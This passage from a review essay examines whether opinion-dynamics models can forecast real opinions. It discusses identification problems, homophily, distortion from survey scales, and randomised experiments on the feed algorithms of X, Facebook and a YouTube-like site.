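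Monti, Pangallo and colleagues (2023), in *On learning agent-based models from data*, predicted new data better than the no-change forecast, but their model describes a housing market. From 20 steps of simulated prices and sales, their method inferred the unobserved incomes of the people in each neighbourhood and then predicted the next five steps. The same model had generated the data for the forecasting test, so its update rule was certain to be correct. The study shows how much a forecast can gain from good estimates of what each agent is like. In an opinion model, the equivalent would be each person's stubbornness, which surveys seldom measure.

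Two projects take their rules from social-media records instead of assuming them. *D-MODD* (2026) measures how likely users of a large online network are to change their opinion, depending on the opinion they hold, and uses these probabilities to calibrate a model. *Inferring the microscopic mechanisms of opinion dynamics using a kinetic Ising model* (2026) finds, in a year of data, that users' opinions follow those of their contacts along an S-shaped curve, and its model reproduces that curve. These measured rules are a better starting point than invented ones, but both results describe the data that went into the models, so they don't show whether the models can forecast opinions.

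The most encouraging results are forecasts of online opinions. *Advancing Opinion Dynamics Modeling with Neural Diffusion-Convection-Reaction Equation* (2026) combines a neural network with equations from physics, and its predictions closely followed the opinions of 50 randomly chosen users in data about an election in Delhi. In *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (2026), agents running on the language model Mistral-7B tracked the average opinion through a validation period in two datasets, one about COVID-19 and one about an election, while opinions in the DeGroot, Friedkin-Johnsen, Hegselmann-Krause and Deffuant models changed too little. A paper by Vendeville, cited in *Uncovering Social Network Activity Using Joint User and Topic Interaction* (2025), reports that the voter model can accurately predict the opinions of individuals online.

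Some opinion models therefore have some predictive power. But models that settle into an equilibrium are easy to beat when opinions keep changing, so a forecast of no change is a more informative comparison. Mistral-7B may also have learned about the pandemic in training. And a neural network may forecast opinions without showing what causes them to change.

### Different rules can fit the same data

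Suppose a survey finds two equal camps at 0.2 and 0.8, and a year later finds them at 0.3 and 0.7. People might be talking to their opponents and moving a sixth of the way towards them each year, or they might be ignoring their opponents and moving a third of the way towards a neutral news source at 0.5. Both rules shrink the gap by a third every year, so they predict 0.37 and 0.63 for the next survey, and more surveys of the same kind would never show which rule is correct. If the two camps stopped talking, the gap would stop closing under the first rule but keep closing at the same rate under the second.

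Statisticians call this an identification problem. Valensise and colleagues had a version of it with all three models they tested, since many combinations of parameters fitted a platform's data almost equally well. They therefore examined the best 5 per cent of combinations, which for their own model means 45, and not just the best one. In the housing model, Monti and colleagues found that different starting distributions of income could explain the same prices and sales equally well. A modeller predicting the effect of an intervention should simulate it with all of the well-fitting combinations and report the range of results.

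Better data can rule out some of the candidates. *Linking theory and empirics* (2021) explains that calibration needs a person's opinion before and after an encounter, and the opinion they encountered. The modeller can then count how often people at opinion $s$ who hear opinion $l$ move to opinion $k$, without choosing a formula first. The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of points on the opinion scale. An 11-point scale has 121 combinations of own and encountered opinion, so 30 encounters for each would take 3,630 in total, and more in practice because some combinations are rare.

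### Friends may have agreed from the start

Friends may be alike because they influence each other, as many models assume, or because similar people become friends. Luan and colleagues found that users follow or reply to people with a narrower range of opinions than they would if the network's links were shuffled. The pattern was strongest in the follower networks, which covered highly contentious topics. They interpret this as support for bounded confidence, but they studied who interacts with whom, not how opinions change. Their data therefore can't show whether distant opinions have less influence.

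Selection alone can produce a pattern that looks like growing influence. Suppose a population is split evenly between yes and no, nobody changes their mind, and half of each person's contacts are opponents. Every month, people drop a fifth of their links to opponents and replace them with links to people chosen at random. The share of like-minded contacts rises from 50 to 55 per cent after one month and to 86 per cent after a year. A modeller who assumed a fixed network and fitted an influence model to these figures would estimate a strong influence where there is none.

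Following the same people over time helps distinguish influence from selection, because influence should appear as a change of opinion after a link forms, and selection as agreement before it. Even then, two friends may change together because they read the same news. Shared news could also explain the S-shaped curve in the kinetic Ising study, since it could move users in the same direction as their contacts. Randomising what people see is the cleanest solution, and experiments on single encounters and on real feeds do this.

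### Survey scales distort distances

A survey answer of 8 is more favourable than a 6, but nobody knows whether the difference between them equals the difference between 6 and 4. Most update rules in this field depend on such distances. In *A New Degree of Freedom for Opinion Dynamics Models*, Carpentras, Dinkelberg and Quayle (2020) illustrate the problem with a supporter and an opponent of Donald Trump who average their opinions. If a scale puts them at 0.9 and 0.3, both end up as supporters at 0.6. A second scale might put the same two people at 0.6 and 0.4, and they would end up neutral at 0.5. A third might put them at 0.6 and 0.2, and both would end up as opponents at 0.4.

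Real answer options are also unevenly spaced. When YouGov asked people to rate common phrases from 0 to 10, "very bad" averaged 1.76, "bad" 2.60, "good" 6.92 and "very good" 7.90. Researchers usually number the options in a typical six-option question, which also includes "somewhat good" and "somewhat bad", from 1 to 6. On that scale, "good" is three times as far from "bad" as from "very good", but by the YouGov ratings it is 4.4 times as far. A confidence bound calibrated on one scale would therefore let different pairs of people influence each other on the other scale.

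Carpentras and Quayle measured how much such errors affect the Deffuant model. They ran the model from opinions on a 101-point reference scale, then again from the same opinions with an error added. They scored the difference between the predictions from 0 (identical) to 100 per cent (the maximum difference).

| Error in the starting opinions | Average difference between predictions |
|---|---|
| none (chance differences between runs) | 5% |
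| four or more answer options | about 5% |
| three answer options | 12% |
| two answer options | 34% |
| random noise with a standard deviation of half the scale | 40% |
| uneven spacing, as between two scales of trust in science | 18% |

The last row uses real data. Carpentras and Quayle built two scales from a survey with five questions about trust in science, using three questions for each, so one question appears in both. Two researchers using different scales would get predictions that differ by 18 per cent on average. Part of that difference does not come from the model, because Carpentras and Quayle compare the final numbers directly, and the same person has different scores on the two scales before the simulation starts.

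*The psychometric house-of-mirrors* (2022) develops the argument, which is still in dispute. Cantone, in *I mildly disagree that our opinions should not be averaged*, objects that its assumptions do not hold in general. *Distorted claims about distortions* (2025), the same authors' reply to another critical paper, maintains that distortion is inherent in many methods of measuring opinions and that modellers should be cautious with survey data.

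Distortion could even make a correct model fail the forecasting test. Suppose people at 0.2 and 0.8 compromise at 0.5, as the Deffuant model predicts. On a survey scale that squares these values, they start at 0.04 and 0.64 and end at 0.25, so their average falls from 0.34 to 0.25. The Deffuant rule can't produce a falling average, so a modeller working with the survey scale would reject it. The calibration is therefore worth repeating with squares and square roots of the answers. If one version fits better, the modeller has in effect calibrated the scale too, and should also test that choice on later data.

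## Comparing predictions with experiments on real platforms

Surveys and online records show that opinions change, but seldom why. The most direct way to test a model's predictions about recommenders is to randomly assign users to different feeds. The modeller first has to turn each prediction into something an experiment can measure.

The models of algorithmic bias make two predictions. A recommender that favours similar opinions should show people a narrower mix of posts than they would see without it. If that narrower mix keeps opposing groups' opinions apart, removing the recommender should reduce polarisation.

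The second prediction depends on the update rule. After a biased recommender has split a population, removing the bias reunites agents who average opinions, but it has no effect on bounded-confidence agents if the gap between the camps exceeds their confidence bound. So if researchers switch off a feed that people have used for years and find no effect, the result is evidence against averaging but not against bounded confidence. Switching a recommender on for people who have not been using one is a better test of whether it causes division.

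### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let its users choose between two feeds. The "Following" feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In the "For you" feed, a recommendation algorithm chose and ordered the posts, including some from accounts they didn't follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to test the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off in the same experiment, without needing X's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer.

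Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and 1,206 the chronological one. The table compares those who had to switch with those who stayed where they were, in percentage points:

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| shares Republican policy priorities, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 |
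| calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| follows at least one political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant except the last, which narrowly missed, while none of the effects of switching it off were significant. Three times as many people took part in the switching-off half of the experiment, so a lack of data doesn't explain the difference. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Neither switch had a measurable effect on affective polarisation or on which party people supported.

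The change seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

### Did the feed favour similar views?

Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The chronological feed shows posts from accounts people chose to follow, which is the baseline a modeller needs.

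Conservative posts made up 5.4 per cent of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3 per cent in their algorithmic feeds. A recommender that favoured similar opinions would have lowered that share. Among Republicans and Independents, the conservative share rose from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent. The recommender promoted conservative posts to both groups, which made Democrats' feeds slightly more mixed. But it also promoted activists from the user's own side more strongly than those from the other side, as a preference for similarity would.

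The mix of account types changed more than the political balance. News outlets' share of posts fell from 27 to 11 per cent, while activists' share rose from 22 to 27 per cent and entertainment accounts' share from 42 to 52 per cent. The average post in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes.

A Deffuant model with algorithmic bias can't reproduce the main result of this experiment, because the model's average opinion never changes, whereas the participants' opinions moved in one direction. The recommender that Perra and Rocha simulated, which moderately promoted one opinion to everybody, is a closer match.

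In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes whatever is engaging, which on X at that time happened to be conservative content. The result therefore doesn't show that X's engineers programmed a conservative preference. If he is right, the same software could favour the left in another country or on another platform. A modeller can represent this by having the recommender rank posts by predicted engagement and letting the supply of posts determine which side benefits. Fixing the direction of the bias in advance would limit the model to X during the summer of the study.

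### Why switching off changed nothing

Gauthier and colleagues explain this result by suggesting that people keep following the accounts the algorithm introduced them to. The researchers recorded what participants saw and also checked what their chronological feeds would have contained at the end of the experiment. Posts by conservative accounts were 60 per cent more common in the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm on than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. The recommender doesn't choose posts for the chronological feed, so the difference came from which accounts people now followed.

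The levels in the two halves of the experiment fit this explanation. People who stayed on the chronological feed gave 38 per cent of their policy priorities to Republican issues. Those who switched the algorithm on ended at 42.5 per cent, close to the 43 per cent among people who had used it all along, so seven weeks seem to have been enough to catch up. But the long-term users had chosen their feed, or at least never changed the default, so they may have differed from the chronological users from the start.

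The same objection applies to the asymmetry itself. Users of the chronological feed were older and more educated, and they used X more. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out that an unmeasured trait, such as a wish for control, affected both the choice of feed and the response to it. The experiment also didn't randomise whom people followed, so a change in attitude could have led them to follow conservative accounts, rather than following those accounts changing their attitude. A cleaner test would switch the algorithm off for everyone and, for a random half, also mute the accounts they had found through it.

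This result gives modellers a reason to let the recommender create links as well as select posts. If agents can follow the accounts it shows them, part of its influence remains through those links after it is switched off, and the model can produce the asymmetry that Gauthier and colleagues found.

### Less like-minded content, the same opinions

Earlier experiments had mostly tested removing the algorithm. During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this substantially changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. This agrees with the null result on X when the algorithm was switched off.

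*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, from the same project, is the closest test of the similarity assumption because it left the algorithm on and reduced only content from like-minded friends, pages and groups. For three months, these sources supplied 36 per cent of what treated users saw, compared with 54 per cent in the control group. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each of the eight outcomes they measured, including affective polarisation and ideological extremity.

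Much of the content that replaced like-minded posts came from sources with no clear leaning, whose share rose from 26 to 36 per cent. The share from opposing sources rose only from 21 to 28 per cent. The treated users saw about 51 fewer like-minded posts a day. If 7 per cent of those were political, as in the typical user's feed, they saw three or four fewer like-minded political posts a day.

The change can be roughly converted into the bias parameter $\gamma$ from Sîrbu and colleagues' model. The control group saw 2.6 like-minded posts for every opposing one, and the treated group saw 1.3. For an agent choosing between partners at distances of 0.1 and 0.4, these ratios correspond to $\gamma$ values of about 0.7 and 0.2, though other distances would give other values. Even 0.7 is well below 1.6, the value at which their population with a bound of 0.32 usually split in two, so the experiment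 may have reduced a bias that was already too weak to divide people.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, increased the bias instead. They built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of these, participants watched a video on gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more from sets of recommendations. Each set of four had two videos from each side for some participants, while for others three of the four matched the side of the video they had just watched.

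The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. Across the three experiments, the only significant effect on the policy opinions of liberals or conservatives was a shift of 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, among conservatives in one experiment. In the same experiment, moderates who started with a conservative video moved by 0.05. A fourth experiment, which showed some people increasingly extreme videos on the minimum wage, also didn't find the large shifts that popular accounts of online radicalisation suggest.

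Slanted recommendations changed what people watched only slightly. They raised the share of like-minded videos that people chose by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives, which over four choices is about a quarter of a video and half a video, respectively. The political side of the opening video, which the researchers picked, did affect moderates' opinions, so a video can evidently influence people even when a slight change in their odds of seeing it does not. Sessions averaged 23 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say the experiment can't rule out effects of long exposure or effects on small, susceptible groups.

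### Hostile posts and affective polarisation

Two posts can take the same position on immigration even though only one of them calls the other party traitors. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this difference matters. It was published in *Science* in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

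The researchers wrote a browser extension that intercepted each participant's "For you" feed on X. A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile. The extension left the feed unchanged for three days and then altered it for seven. In one experiment it moved hostile posts far down the feed, and in another it added more that matched the participant's political side. Across both experiments, 1,256 people finished in the summer of 2024.

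| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Posts moved per person per day | 85 down | 11 up |
| Exposure to hostile posts, compared with controls | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |

The changes in warmth are about as large as those in American society over roughly three years. They are also uncertain, as the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction in hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06. The anger had faded by the final survey. That survey came only a day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted.

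The experiment with more hostile posts helps in choosing an update rule. The added posts came from the participants' own side and made them colder towards the other side. Distancing can't explain this, because participants were reacting to allies. The result is closer to argument exchange, where an ally supplies another reason to dislike the opponents. A model of affective polarisation therefore needs a second variable for each agent, its warmth towards the other side, and posts that can change that warmth without changing the agent's position on an issue.

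These results also help explain the Facebook experiment. Reducing like-minded sources lowered the share of posts that Facebook classed as uncivil only from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent, a drop of about one post a day. In Piccardi and colleagues' sample, hostile posts made up over a tenth of the feed before the extension removed most of them. If hostility drives affective polarisation, changing whose posts people see will have little effect unless it also removes much of the hostility. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarisation either, perhaps because both of X's feeds contained many hostile posts, although they didn't measure hostility in this way.

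### A recommender that learns from arguments

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) suggests why a feed might favor friction. The researchers asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, security and caring for others. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from accounts these users followed. They then compared each user's ranking of the values with how common the values were in those posts and how strongly the "For you" feed promoted them.

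People followed accounts that broadly shared their values (average correlation 0.30), but the values the recommender promoted correlated at −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive. In this study, the users' choice of accounts produced the similarity, and the recommender counteracted it.

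Epstein and colleagues think replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted what agreed with their values, but their replies were much less aligned, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values on average. Replies were only 6.8 per cent of the reactions, but X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If all the other reactions were likes, replies would account for up to about two thirds of the total weight. A user who keeps arguing with posts they dislike would then see more posts like them.

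This part of the study is suggestive at best. The researchers observed the feeds without changing them, and the data on individual reactions cover 149 people and 961 reactions, only about 65 of which would be replies. Values also differ from opinions, since two people who both value security may disagree about gun control.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that the political posts selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side than those in a chronological feed, and that users were less likely to prefer them. Yet the company's internal tests showed that the ranking made people spend longer on the platform. A model that uses time or clicks to measure satisfaction would miss that people can spend longer on a platform that shows them political posts they like less.

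A negative $\gamma$ in Sîrbu and colleagues' formula simulates a recommender that favours posts that clash with a user's views. At $\gamma = -1$, an agent with one potential partner at an opinion distance of 0.1 and another at 0.4 meets the more distant one 80 per cent of the time. The update rule then matters even more, because a modeller who assumes the wrong sign for the recommender and the wrong rule for the agents could get a realistic-looking result from two errors that cancel out.

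X's algorithm may also have changed since the study. Nikita Bier, a former head of product at X, said the company later cut recommendations of "rage bait" about tenfold, according to 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026). He gave no data. If he is right, a model calibrated to X's 2024 feed no longer describes the current one.

### One person's feed and everybody's feed

All these experiments changed the feeds of a small fraction of users and left their friends' feeds the same. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in 2020, and roughly 12,000 of them saw fewer like-minded posts. Simulations usually change the recommender for the whole population, so each agent's contacts also change their opinions and pass the effect on.

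A recommender can shift opinion much more when everyone uses it than when one person does. Suppose each person's opinion settles at a weighted average, with 10 per cent of the weight on recommended posts and 90 per cent on their friends' average opinion, and a new recommender shifts the opinion in those posts by 0.1. If only one person gets it, their opinion moves by 0.01. If everyone gets it, friends also influence one another, and the whole population eventually moves by 0.1, ten times as far. With a multiplier that large, an individual effect too small for the Facebook experiment to detect could correspond to a population shift of more than one standard deviation.

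A null result in such an experiment therefore neither refutes nor supports a model of a whole population over several years. The factor of ten comes from assuming that friends have nine times the weight of the feed, and the experiments on single encounters give little reason to think people are that easily influenced. If the feed's direct effect on opinion is exactly zero, the multiplied effect is also zero.

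A fairer comparison is to simulate the experiment. The modeller can run the model with the recommender on, then change the recommender for only one agent in a hundred, and stop once each agent has seen as many posts as a person sees in seven weeks. The change in those agents is the model's prediction for the experiment. If it matches the data, the modeller can change the recommender for everyone and report the result as a prediction for the population.

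Some models would fail this test. Rossi and colleagues model a news reader whose opinion shifts with each headline. When the reader's initial opinion is 0.3 and each headline has a weight of 0.15, removing personalisation moves the opinion from 0.60 to 0.15, and nearly all of that change happens within ten headlines. Facebook users in the control group saw 267 posts a day. If 7 per cent were news, they would have seen ten headlines in less than a day. Such a rapid change is hard to reconcile with the absence of any detectable effect after three months, even though a chronological feed isn't an even mix of both sides, because people still see the friends they chose. The mechanism might be compatible with the experiment if each headline had a much smaller weight, but the modeller would then have to check whether it still produces the same result on a realistic timescale.

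Platforms could also measure the population effect more directly by randomising whole communities. If Facebook changed the feed for everyone in some towns and for nobody in others, most people in the treated towns would have friends with the same feed. The comparison would then include some of the influence between friends, although people outside each town would still influence its residents considerably. Precision would depend more on the number of towns than on the number of users.

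### Does ranking change what people post?

Even an experiment on whole towns would miss some effects if the people who write the posts live elsewhere. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that research has focused too much on readers. Ranking also rewards certain messages, so the people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply gradually changes for everyone. On this view, ranking could do serious long-term harm even if its effects on readers' beliefs over a few weeks are small or mixed.

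An invented example shows how an experiment on readers could miss the effect of ranking on what authors write. Suppose 20 per cent of political posts are attacks on opponents, and each attack gets three times as much engagement as any other post. Attacks then receive 43 per cent of the engagement. If authors close a tenth of the gap between attacks' share of posts and their share of engagement every month, attacks make up 51 per cent of posts after a year. If researchers then assigned readers to a ranked or a chronological feed, both feeds would draw on a pool of posts that ranking had already changed. This was true of the chronological group in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, since many of the authors it followed were writing for an audience that mostly used the algorithmic feed.

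There is good evidence that political attacks are rewarded with engagement. Petrova (2026), in *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds*, reports on an analysis of millions of posts by members of the US Congress, in which attacks on the other party drew far more engagement than posts about legislative achievements. This doesn't show that ranking is the reason, since followers might engage with attacks just as much in a chronological feed, or that politicians respond to the reward by attacking more often. Theoretical models such as Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio's *Ranking for engagement* describe a feedback loop between user behaviour and ranking, but a model can't establish how strong the loop is on a real platform.

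Clementson's argument is plausible, but it predicts harm even where readers show no change, so the experiments on readers can't refute it. A platform could test it by randomly giving some authors' attacks less reach than others', without telling them, and counting how many attacks each group writes over the following months. If authors learn from reach, those whose attacks reach fewer people should write fewer of them. If both groups keep posting the same mix, the argument fails at its central step, which is that authors learn from reach.

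That experiment would still miss authors who join or leave because of the ranking. Researchers could include them by tracking all posts on a platform as it introduces a new ranking in some countries before others. X's reported change allows a weaker version of this test. If X cut recommendations of rage bait tenfold, politicians and activists who post on several platforms should since have become less aggressive on X than elsewhere. If their aggression fell on every platform at once, the cause would more likely be a calmer period in politics.

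Modellers can prepare for such data by letting agents adjust their posts in response to the engagement they receive, with the speed of adjustment as a parameter. Most models in this field either fix the content of posts or derive it from the author's opinion, which amounts to setting that speed to zero.
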